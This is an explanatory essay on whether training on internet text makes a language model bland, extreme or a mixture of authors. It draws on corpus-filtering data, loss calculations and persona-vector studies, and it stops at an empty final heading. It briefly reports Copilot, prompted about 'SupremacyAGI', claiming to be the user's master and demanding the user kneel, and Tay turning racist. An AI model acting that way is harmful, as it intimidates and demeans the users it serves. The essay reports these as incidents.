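# Does training on the whole internet make a language model bland or extreme?

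## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public internet, including encyclopedia articles, news, fiction, product reviews and forum threads. The writers differ in knowledge, temper and style. Some observers expect training to average out these differences and produce a voice that matches no individual writer's, while others expect the loudest and most dramatic writers to dominate.

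An encyclopedia entry would continue the prompt "Daylight saving time" with "is the practice of setting clocks forward by one hour in the warmer months". A parent on a forum might write "never bothered me until we had kids". Some other author writes "IS A SCAM and I have said so for TWENTY YEARS". If a model has trained on all of them and sees only the three words of the prompt, which voice should it use?

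A model trained only to predict text does best when it gives each kind of writer a probability proportional to how often that kind of writer produces text with the same opening. But a company that sells a chatbot wants one dependable voice that suits most customers. Developers train the model to predict text first and to serve as a chatbot afterwards, and much of the confusion about bland and extreme AI text comes from treating these two stages as one.

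### From text prediction to a chat assistant

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Daylight saving time", a lower-case "is" might get 0.4 and a capitalised "IS" 0.01. Sampling means drawing one token according to these probabilities, or by a rule that favours the likelier ones, then adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes in this form:

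P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so an early token can strongly affect the rest of the text. Once the model has sampled "IS" in capitals, more capitals and outrage become likely.

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model predicts each next token in existing text, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a base model given "What's the capital of France?" may well produce "What's the capital of Germany?", because quiz questions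 tend to come in lists.

Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still predicts tokens, but now it learns to imitate example answers. Preference training pushes it towards whole answers that raters, or a model of the raters, rank above the alternatives. Its main forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a "reward model" to score answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards gives credit for answers that a program can verify, such as the solution to a mathematics problem.

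Lambert shows the difference by giving two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continued the text with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model of the Llama 3.1 line, output only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

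*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the set of characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, because their values stay the same and the situation explains the difference in style. A model can write in many personas, and its default is the one that appears when the prompt doesn't specify any. In chat models, this is usually the helpful Assistant that post-training cultivates, according to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026).

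### Three hypotheses

Under the averaged-author hypothesis, training produces a model that writes like a single author whose knowledge, opinions and manner are the averages of all the writers in the training data. Its output should then be near the middle of the population and vary little, and the rare voices at either end should disappear. Public complaints about AI prose often assume something like this. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports a warning that pursuing ChatGPT-level polish dulls authentic voices and leaves a "LinkedIn average", the bland corporate style of that networking site.

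The salient-authors hypothesis holds that dramatic, angry or otherwise striking writers shape the output beyond their share of the training text. The centre of the output should then lie closer to these writers than the centre of the training text does, and the tails should be fatter. The spread grows if these writers gain some influence, but shrinks if they take over completely. Popular versions of the hypothesis tend to leave out the words "beyond their share". Fortune (2020) wrote that systems trained on filthy text "learn to parrot the filth", and recalled Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that turned racist after internet pranksters fed it offensive remarks. But a model that produces filth only as often as it occurs in the training text is reproducing that text accurately, so to show dominance one would have to measure how much of the input was offensive and find a larger share in the output.

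On the mixture-of-authors hypothesis, the model keeps the writers apart and the context determines how much weight each one gets. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, state it formally with an integral over unseen speaker states. For a finite list of authors z it becomes a sum:

p(text | context) = Σ_z p(text | context, z) × p(z | context)

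The formula also averages, but it averages probabilities. A mixture in effect picks one writer and produces that writer's text, whereas an averaged author would blend the writers' traits and produce text from the blend. For a vague prompt, the centre, spread and tails of the model's output should match those of the people who might have written the prompt, and a more specific prompt should shift all three. In theory, the pretraining penalty favours this outcome.

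*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a toy experiment that shows the difference between blending and mixing. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 generated encyclopedia articles by three kinds of author in equal numbers. One kind believed a set of claims A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both, even where the claims contradicted each other. Each article contained ten claims from a single author, with no label to show who had written it. Of the articles the trained model produced, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and the remaining 36% fitted only an author who believed both. If the model had blended the authors, nearly every article would have mixed claims from A and B. The model's internal state halfway through an article was also enough to identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. However, the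 experiment doesn't test the effect of salience, because no author was more striking than another, and real writers don't fall into three uniform groups.

There is anecdotal evidence of the same ability in a full-sized model. The Understanding AI article describes a test in which the base version of Llama 3.1 405B was given 143 words of a newly written piece by the tester's colleague, Timothy B. Lee, and named Lee as the writer. Its attempt to continue in Lee's style was poor. Recognising an author and writing convincingly as that author are separate skills, and the mixture hypothesis requires both.

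The hypotheses can also hold at different stages of training. Minder and colleagues call the usual assistant an "interpolation of voices" from the pretraining text, which sounds like averaging, and Lu and colleagues trace the Assistant to a mix of many character types. But both groups start from a pretrained model that can play many characters, so any averaging may happen after pretraining.

### Centre, spread and tails

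An example with invented numbers helps to distinguish the predictions. Suppose that 100 texts in the training data begin with "Daylight saving time", and that a reader scores each for hostility to the clock change, from 0 for none to 10 for fury. Fifty are encyclopedic and score 0, forty are mild grumbles and score 3, and ten are rants and score 10. The mean is 2.2, a score that no text received. The mode, the most common score, is 0. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the mean, is about 3.0.

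The table compares these figures with what several models might produce. In the salient-authors row, rants grow from 10% to 40% of the output, and the other two kinds of text make up 30% each. The row for a prompt in capitals assumes that the capitals raise the weight of the ranters to 80% and leave 18% for the grumblers.

| Source of the texts | Mean | Mode | Standard deviation | Share of rants |
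|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 2.2 | 0 | 3.0 | 10% |
| Averaged author | 2.2 | 2.2 | near 0 | 0% |
| Salient authors | 4.9 | 10 | 4.3 | 40% |
| Mixture, plain prompt | 2.2 | 0 | 3.0 | 10% |
| Mixture, prompt in capitals | 8.5 | 10 | 2.9 | 80% |
| Mixture, always choosing the likeliest kind of text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The averaged author and the mixture have the same mean, so a study can distinguish them only if it measures the spread of a model's opinions as well as the average. In the last row, the output is as uniform as the averaged author's, but the model is still the ordinary mixture, including its ranters. Only the rule for choosing among its options has changed. Uniform output is therefore weak evidence that training averaged anything. A burst of rants is equally ambiguous, since it could come from salient authors or from a prompt that sounded like a rant.

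"Bland" and "extreme" can also describe the same system. In the simplest case, most outputs are mild and a few are extreme. If one output in a thousand is a rant, a person who reads twenty has a 98% chance of seeing none, while a service that produces a million outputs a day will produce about a thousand rants. A model can also be extreme in position but lacking in variety, as when an assistant responds to every question with the same delight. Researchers call the concentration of outputs on a few similar answers mode collapse. The term refers only to the lack of variety, so the repeated answers can be wild or tame.

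The prompt can also determine whether a model sounds bland or extreme. In February 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was usually polite. According to Understanding AI, a Reddit user then complained to it about its supposed new name, SupremacyAGI, and about being legally required to worship it. The prompt spread, and Copilot responded to it by claiming to be the user's master and telling them to kneel. Microsoft patched the fault within days. An average over all of Copilot's conversations that month would probably still have looked dull.

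### Why a finding about an assistant is not a finding about pretraining

Most people have only used post-trained models, so most impressions of "how AI writes" describe the result of a long process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is the technical report on a family of models whose developers published the data and code for every stage. It describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, two further stages of base-model training, and then SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Any of these stages could have introduced a flat tone. *Why AI writing is mid*, an Interconnects essay by someone who trains such models, attributes almost all of the familiar chatty style to post-training, but this is a practitioner's judgement with no measurement behind it.

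Kang and colleagues measured something close to it. They objected that earlier studies had treated poor imitation of people as a failing of language models in general, without checking whether post-training had caused it. So they compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models, asking each to write the next turn of a human speaker in real conversations. They scored the results with MAUVE, which measures how closely the distribution of a batch of machine text matches that of a batch of human text, with a maximum score of 1. On Reddit threads and two collections of chatbot conversations, the base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and the post-trained versions scored substantially lower. The comparison is imperfect because the base models received only the dialogue, while the post-trained models were also instructed to simulate a user. Even so, testing only the post-trained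 models would have led to the wrong conclusion about pretraining.

Taking an assistant out of its usual dialogue also does not always recover the base model's behavior. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant a harmless probability exercise, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. Although the model was completing the user's words, not the Assistant's, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty versions of the test, Claude's base model typically stayed near even odds. Marks and colleagues find that post-trained models usually resemble base models outside a chat, which makes the exceptions easy to miss.

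Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for the training that followed. A current base model may therefore already have had some training as an assistant, so its style is not purely that of the web. Researchers can check how much this matters, at least for Olmo 3, because the developers also released versions of the model saved before that material was added.

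## Whose writing is in the training data

If a model reproduces a mixture of authors, its voice depends on who those authors are. Most people write little or nothing online, so the authors don't represent humanity. Developers also discard nearly everything they collect and repeat some of what remains, so the mixture doesn't represent the internet either. A test of the salient-authors hypothesis therefore has to compare a model's output with the finished corpus, where rants may be much more or less common than on the web.

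### Who writes online

A common rule of thumb is that 1% of an online community's members produce almost all of its activity, 9% contribute a little and 90% only read. Participation is more even in some communities. *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* describes a support group in which 60% of the 774 members had joined a discussion, but even there ten people wrote 42% of the posts.

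Political talk can be even more concentrated. According to Slashdot's *Are a Few People Ruining the Internet For the Rest of Us?*, the psychologist Jay Van Bavel and colleagues Claire Robertson and Kareena del Rosario found that 10% of users produce roughly 97% of political tweets. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, reprinted in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users*, they argue that norms are often more extreme on social media than offline, and that people come away with a false idea of what others think.

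Platform design may contribute. Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll (2023), in *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression*, simulated people who learn from the reactions to their posts. These simulated people generally expressed more extreme opinions when they could see the number of likes but not the number of negative reactions, which is how most large platforms work.

The best figures on hostility come from Reddit. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 18 months of data in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* and found that 3.1% of active accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment. Those accounts wrote 33.3% of everything on the site, but that figure includes all their comments, most of which could be harmless. Someone who posts ten thousand comments also has far more chances to post a severely toxic one than someone who posts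 ten.

The share of accounts also depends on the threshold for severe toxicity. For the 3.1% figure, a comment counts as severely toxic if Google's Perspective classifier estimates that nine in ten people would see it that way. With a threshold of five in ten, the share rises to 33.1%. The data therefore show that heavy posters wrote much of Reddit and that many of them were sometimes nasty, but not that most of the text is nasty.

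Part of the funhouse effect also disappears when a crawler, a program that collects web pages, copies a site. Platforms show some posts to millions of people and others to nobody, and Lee and colleagues cite evidence that the platforms' algorithms amplify negative content. A crawler collects posts regardless of how many people saw them, so an outrageous post with a million views is still one post. Writers whose posts go viral therefore lose much of their advantage in the training data, though prolific writers keep theirs.

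### From the crawl to the corpus

The records published with Olmo 3 allow readers to trace a single page into its pretraining corpus, Dolma 3. Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which held 252.6 billion documents from before the end of 2024. Suppose one of those documents is a forum thread where someone calls daylight saving time a scam, in capitals.

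The first filters use simple rules to discard addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols, too much repetition or common spam phrases. A language classifier then keeps only English. Together these steps remove 84.6% of the documents. An angry English thread written in capitals would probably remain, because capitals don't count as symbols and anger doesn't count as spam. The language classifier would remove a thread in Portuguese, even a calm one.

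Deduplication then removed exact copies, which made up 67% of the remaining documents, and near-copies, which made up 23% of what was left. A last pass cut long passages that recurred across pages, leaving 9.7 billion documents. If someone pastes the same rant on fifty sites, about one copy stays in the corpus, but all fifty can stay if each is newly written.

Classifiers then sort the pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 tiers of quality. Pages in higher tiers enter the corpus more often. Ettinger and colleagues give an example in which the bottom 40% of pages drop out and the top 5% appear seven times, the most they allow. Because the ranking works within topics, the thread is ranked only against other pages on its topic. If it ranks low enough, it is left out, even though a top-ranked explainer on the same subject appears seven times.

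The developers also chose how much each topic should contribute. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them on mathematics, code and question answering, and calculated which mixture should do best. That mixture contained far more science, technology and software than the web pages they started from. They chose it to raise test scores, not to represent the population of writers.

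The table gives each source's share of the tokens in the cleaned pool of 9.31 trillion and in the final mix of 5.93 trillion.

| Source | Share of pool | Share of final mix |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Research papers in LaTeX | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

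No social network is listed as a separate source, so forum posts enter only through the general crawl. Wikipedia's share is so small that an encyclopedic tone in the model must come mostly from other sources, such as academic documents and explanatory web pages. The final mix draws on about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of those in the original snapshots.

### What the filters keep

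Ettinger and colleagues measured "quality" with a classifier trained to distinguish ordinary web text from a set of reference examples. These included synthetic instructions, transcripts of conversations with chatbots, and material from a Reddit forum where people explain things as if to a five-year-old. A page scores well if it looks more like these examples than like ordinary web text. *Gaperon* (2025) describes the classifier used for OLMo 2, the previous model in the family, in similar terms, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that only the top 10% of OLMo 2's web pages were kept.

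Concern about such filters predates these models. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), by Gururangan and colleagues, tested the type of filter used for OpenAI's GPT-3 on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to classify articles as high quality if they came from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) labelled a cleaned web corpus by topic and format, then compared it with what two popular newer filters selected. The FineWeb-Edu filter predicts how a language model would rate a text's educational value, while the DCLM filter selects text that resembles a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations. Both increased the share of knowledge articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. The DCLM filter was less strict about informal text and kept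 far more comment sections and creative writing than FineWeb-Edu did.

Developers accept this shift because filtering improves test scores. In the same experiments, average accuracy on nine tests rose from 51.6% without a quality filter to 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu and 55.1% with DCLM. But the models became worse at predicting held-out text. Their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 12.1 to 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu and 14.0 with DCLM. Changing only the proportions of topics and formats raised it to 12.9 at most, so choosing individual pages moved the training data much further from the original web.

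Filtering web text with chat transcripts as the examples of good writing doesn't leave only text that reads like chat transcripts. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that this kind of filtering helps by removing bad text, and that the remaining text does not resemble the examples. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that its highest-ranked pages were knowledge-rich and well structured, while its lowest-ranked pages were poorly written or uninformative. This evidence suggests that the filters penalize bad writing, and that they penalize angry text mainly when it is badly written.

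Filtering can also remove dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use. A classifier identified it in 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered corpus and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. Of 16 automatic filters, 13 were more likely to remove it than the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Native speakers who checked a sample found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents, so the counts are rough and probably too high.

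In C4, a widely used web corpus, the same annotators judged that 51% of the surviving texts with such features probably did not come from native speakers of the dialect. Some were marketing posts that imitated it in an exaggerated way. So a corpus can be formal overall and still contain a caricature of a particular group.

Toxicity filters seem the most direct way to remove loud voices, but their use varies. *OLMo* (2024) lists content filtering as a separate step in building the first Dolma corpus. The main account of Dolma 3's web filtering includes a blocklist of adult and spam sites but no toxicity classifier.

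Such filters also remove text that people would keep. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four of them, including the toxicity classifier from the first Dolma, on sentences from Common Crawl. Two annotators reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so this is not an error rate for the whole web. A blocklist of sexual vocabulary caused much of the problem. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the blocklist flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 49% of those mentioning cisgender people.

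All four filters passed 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model classed as toxic or demeaning. The filters can remove a calm article because it contains a forbidden word, yet keep an insult that uses ordinary vocabulary.

### Chat transcripts and machine-written text

Dolma 3's main pretraining mix contains no deliberately added chat data, but its crawl runs to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT launched. It must therefore include some pages that people wrote with chatbots, though the proportion is unknown. Chat data is deliberately added in the next stage, midtraining, which uses 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the main stage's total.

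The datasets that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic make up about 57.5% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix. Mathematics accounts for 19 percentage points, questions and answers for 14, Python code for 10, worked reasoning for 8 and instruction data for 6. One dataset began as threads from academic Reddit forums. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrote them as multiple-choice questions, which passed on the posters' knowledge to Olmo 3 but not their tone.

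The amounts are small, but data used late in training can have a large effect. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that models memorise text most strongly near the end of training. In one trial, they left in the special markers that separate the turns of a chat. The base model then inserted these markers into its answers, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. The final mix separates the turns with blank lines instead.

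The Olmo 3 base model learned other characters besides the assistant's voice, and it learned them much earlier. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) searched saved versions of Olmo 3 for persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that make its text more evil, flattering, rude or humorous when researchers add them as it writes. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for evil was close to its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour was still weak at the end. The cleaned web text evidently still contained enough villainy for the model to learn from, and the model learned it long before the instruction data arrived.

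### Which steps favour loud voices

Vocal people are most overrepresented in the raw text, before developers process it, because people who post constantly write more of it and those who post about politics are an unusually committed minority. Deduplication partly corrects this. Quality scores and topic weights favour explanatory prose, and midtraining adds many exam questions, worked solutions and assistant answers. Toxicity filters remove some abuse, but word lists are too crude to select for moderate views.

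The filtered corpus is probably more formal than the web, though formal writing can still be extreme. Both filters that Wettig and colleagues studied increased the share of pages about politics, and a well-organised manifesto would probably outrank a rambling plea for compromise. None of these studies scored text for anger or extremity before and after each step, so the overall effect on tone is an inference from the kinds of page that remain. Experiments that add text from the forum 4chan to a corpus test this more directly. A base model that sounds measured may be reproducing a measured corpus rather than averaging different voices.

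## Why next-token prediction learns many authors, not one average author

Even a heavily filtered corpus contains both calm and angry writers. Whether a model averages them, favours the angry ones or learns each separately depends partly on what pretraining penalises. One can work out the answer by hand for a very simple corpus.

Suppose people write about the clock change using only the words "disaster" and "fine". Calm authors make up 80% of the writers and write "disaster" with probability 0.1. Ranters make up the other 20% and write it with probability 0.9. If all texts have the same length, the share that begin with "disaster" is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

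### What minimises the loss

At the start of a text, a model has no evidence about the author and must give "disaster" some probability q. Averaged over the corpus, its penalty, which researchers call the loss, is:

L(q) = −0.26 ln q − 0.74 ln(1 − q)

| Probability given to "disaster" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.20 |
| 0.10 (the calm authors' rate) | 0.68 |
| 0.26 (the rate in the corpus) | 0.57 |
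| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 (the ranters' rate) | 1.73 |

The loss is lowest when q equals the true share. It is higher for a model that copies only the calm majority, and much higher for one that copies only the ranters.

The same is true for any vocabulary and any context. Let p(x | c) be the share of cases in which token x follows context c in the corpus, and q(x | c) the probability that the model gives it. The average loss in that context, known as the cross-entropy, splits into two terms:

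−Σ p(x | c) ln q(x | c) = −Σ p(x | c) ln p(x | c) + Σ p(x | c) ln [p(x | c) / q(x | c)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is in itself. No model can reduce it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the corpus. Since ln t is at most t − 1, setting t = q/p shows that the divergence is at least Σ p − Σ q, which is zero. It equals zero only when q matches p for every token.

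The loss is lowest when the model's predictions match the corpus's conditional distribution, which is how often each token follows a given context. The loss has no term for tone, so moderate or dramatic predictions lower it only if they match what people wrote.

### Surprising words and larger corrections

Unexpected words incur larger penalties, which might give dramatic writers more influence. When q is 0.26, the penalty is 1.35 for each "disaster" and 0.30 for each "fine". Training adjusts the model to reduce these penalties, so a single "disaster" changes the model more than a single "fine" does.

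To see why this doesn't favour the ranters in the end, it helps to look at the size of each adjustment. A language model computes a raw score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss gives the push that each word exerts on the score for "disaster". Every "disaster" in the corpus pushes it up by 1 − q, and every "fine" pushes it down by q. The average push is:

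0.26 × (1 − q) − 0.74 × q = 0.26 − q

When q is 0.10, the net push is 0.16 upward. When q reaches 0.26, each "disaster" still pushes almost three times as hard as each "fine", but "fine" occurs almost three times as often, so the two cancel out. Above 0.26, the net push is downward. Surprise makes the model correct an underestimate quickly, but q still settles at 0.26.

A model may learn to recognise a ranter earlier than a slightly gloomy author, because doing so reduces its loss far more. Predicting a ranter's text as if a calm author had written it adds 1.76 per word to the loss. Making the same mistake with a slightly gloomy author, who writes "disaster" 20% of the time, adds 0.04. Learning to recognise ranters earlier is different from overestimating how common they are.

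### Two authors or one blend

At the first word, an averaged author and a mixture of authors make the same prediction. They differ from the second word on. Once the model has seen "disaster", it can update the ranters' weight with Bayes's rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

0.2 × 0.9 / 0.26 = 0.69

The probability that the next word is also "disaster" is then 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.65. A model of a single blended author gives 0.26 again, because it has no probabilities over authors to update. The table compares the two-word texts each model would produce.

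| Text | Mixture of two authors | One blended author |
|---|---|---|
| "disaster" twice | 17% | 7% |
| One of each, in either order | 18% | 38% |
| "fine" twice | 65% | 55% |

The blended author produces too many texts that mix the two words and too few that repeat the same one. Its loss on the second word is 0.57, compared with 0.44 for a model that uses the first word to update its estimate of who the author is. The updating model's advantage grows in longer texts, because the author's identity becomes nearly certain and the loss falls towards 0.33 per word.

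In ten-word texts, "disaster" appears 2.6 times on average under either model, but the standard deviation is 3.3 for the mixture and 1.4 for the blend. Texts that use the word eight or more times make up 19% of the mixture's output and about one in 1,800 of the blend's.

The mixture can generate text one word at a time without first choosing an author. If it samples "disaster" first, that word is evidence about the author and makes a rant more likely. The probability of sampling "disaster" twice this way is 0.26 × 0.65 = 0.17. Choosing an author first and having that author write both words gives the same probability: 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17.

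Kang and colleagues checked whether real models come close to the distribution of human text. If they do, a model should predict human text about as well as text it generated itself. This was nearly true of the base models they tested, but post-trained versions predicted their own text very well and human text much worse. The result is good evidence that base models are not overconfident, but it doesn't rule out averaging, because the blended author would also pass, with a loss of 0.57 on both kinds of text. A stronger test would be to look for signs that the model keeps track of who is writing.

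### Evidence that models track a hidden source

Research on this question in transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, builds on *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024). Shai and colleagues generated training text with hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states and emit a token at each move. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each state and revise it after every token. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state. In the two-author example, the belief state is just the weight on the ranters, which rises from 0.20 to 0.69 after one "disaster" and to 0.95 after another.

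One of their processes had three hidden states and three tokens. When they plotted every possible belief state inside a triangle, the points formed a fractal. They then trained a transformer only to predict the next token, recorded its internal activity, and looked for a linear map from that activity to the correct belief states. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. As a control, they shuffled which belief state went with which input, and the mapped points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

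Another process had 36 belief states, many of which led to the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the model's internal states closely followed distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed differences in the next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept information about the source that would matter only later in the text, rather than merging states that gave the same next-token prediction. Keeping such information should also help a model tell authors apart, since an angry letter and a polite one can both begin with "Dear editor".

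In these processes the hidden state can change at every step, whereas a text usually has the same author throughout. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) comes closer to this by training transformers on sequences of coin flips, with each sequence generated by one of many biased coins. Each coin is like an author with fixed habits. The models' predictions improved as they saw more flips from the same coin, as we would expect if they were inferring which coin it was.

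A model may not use a belief state that researchers find inside it. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) tested for this by changing the belief state directly. They trained 45 tiny transformers on groups of three symbols. One symbol was a cause, set to plus or minus at random. The other two were its effects, and each matched the cause with a fixed probability, such as 0.9. The symbols came in random order, so a model often had to infer the cause from its effects. When the probability is 0.9, one plus effect makes a plus cause 90% likely, and two make it about 99% likely.

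Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction in the models' internal activity that represented the evidence about the cause. Pushing the activity along this direction moved the predictions for the cause and for the unseen effect together, roughly as Bayes's rule requires. The models also made reasonable inferences from combinations they had never been trained on, but in those cases they gave too little weight to a second piece of evidence. Each model had only 4,051 adjustable numbers, and the researchers warn that the results don't transfer directly to large models.

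### Traits and sources in larger models

Andreas describes an early example from real text, in which Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. They found that a single artificial neuron tracked whether a review was favourable. The neuron predicted the ratings, grouped into positive and negative, with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed it at a high or low value, the model wrote positive or negative reviews to match. A model that had learned an average reviewer would not have had a neuron that controlled sentiment in this way.

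The persona vectors that appear so early in Olmo 3's pretraining provide similar evidence for broader traits. To find the vector for evil, Moskvoretskii and colleagues had the model continue stories about a character called Alex, such as one in which he finds a neighbour's wallet. Alex was described as meaning to cause harm in one version and as harmless in the other. The researchers used another language model to select only the continuations that clearly showed the intended character. The persona vector was the difference between the model's average internal activity in the two sets.

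Adding this vector while the model answered neutral prompts made its answers moderately more evil. In one comparison, it raised the average score by about 13 points, from 1.6 out of 100. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the vector for evil develops long before the one for humour because evil is simple and common online, while humour takes more skill with language. This fits the earlier calculation, in which striking authors are worth recognising sooner. But they didn't train models on corpora with different amounts of evil or humour, so the explanation remains untested.

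Vectors from early in pretraining also worked on the finished assistant, which suggests that post-training adjusted existing characters without erasing them. SFT weakened only the rudeness vector's effect. The evil and flattery vectors weakened mainly during DPO, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. When the researchers repeated the work on Apertus, another open model, most of the pattern held, but evil vectors taken from most points in pretraining had almost no effect on the assistant. These vectors represent traits that many writers share, so they show that a model can separate rude text from polite text, but not that it represents each author separately.

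In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website before each document for the first 90% of training. The model had to predict only the document, not this label. They left the labels out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. They call the method MeCo, short for metadata conditioning then cooldown.

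A model trained on 160 billion tokens, with each document labeled with its website's name, scored as well on ten standard tests as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. The gain was the same when the researchers replaced each name with a random string. The labels evidently helped by showing which documents came from the same website, regardless of what the names meant.

The labels also gave users some control over the output. Gao and colleagues generated 4,096 short texts with no prompt and another 4,096 after the label for English Wikipedia, then scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. With the label, the texts were several times less toxic than those from an ordinary model with no prompt. The label also made an ordinary model's texts less toxic, but the effect was smaller.

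Labels affected accuracy as well. On common-sense questions, the MeCo model got 54.7% right with no label and 60.9% with the label for a trivia site. With the label for 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, it got 53.6%. Wikipedia supplied only about 0.26% of the documents in the corpus, so even a source with a small share can keep a distinct character. The toxicity result doesn't isolate the effect on tone, though, because a Wikipedia label also changes what the texts are about.

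### The simulator view

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer using the name janus, gives an influential version of this picture. It distinguishes between a simulator, which is the trained model, and its simulacra, which are the characters and events in the text it generates. The simulator is related to its simulacra much as the laws of physics are related to the objects they govern. The same laws govern storms and calm days but are not themselves stormy or calm. On this view, simulacra can be bland or extreme, but a base model is neither.

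According to the essay, a model trained on prediction can simulate competent or foolish characters with any goals, including incompatible ones. It will also write falsehoods where a human author probably would, because training favours realistic text over true text. Where the context leaves the next token uncertain, the model achieves a lower loss by spreading probability over the possibilities.

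Later that year, Andreas reached a similar view using the toy encyclopedia whose authors held conflicting beliefs. The trained model had no consistent set of beliefs overall, but it could write as an author who did. Andreas set the model's internal state to its average over articles by authors who believed the claims in set A. After that, 89% of the articles the model wrote contained only A claims, although it had never been trained to follow such a setting.

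Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply the idea of simulacra to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They compare a chatbot to a player in a game of 20 questions who never settles on an object. The chatbot only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer narrows down the objects that would fit. If the user gives up, asks for the solution and regenerates the reply several times, the chatbot may name different objects. A character in a conversation can be equally unsettled at first and become more definite as the text goes on.

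Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model has no authentic voice. A user who provokes a chatbot into threats or abuse has shown that the model can produce such a character, but hasn't uncovered its true self. Marks and colleagues credit these three works as forerunners of their persona selection model, in which post-training selects and refines one of the characters learned in pretraining.

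The simulator view describes the text a model produces and is a less reliable guide to how the model works inside. Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, someone who posts the product of two large primes, followed by the primes, only had to multiply, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what comes next. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether models contain explicit representations of characters, which is why the experiments on internal activity matter.

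### Where blending does occur

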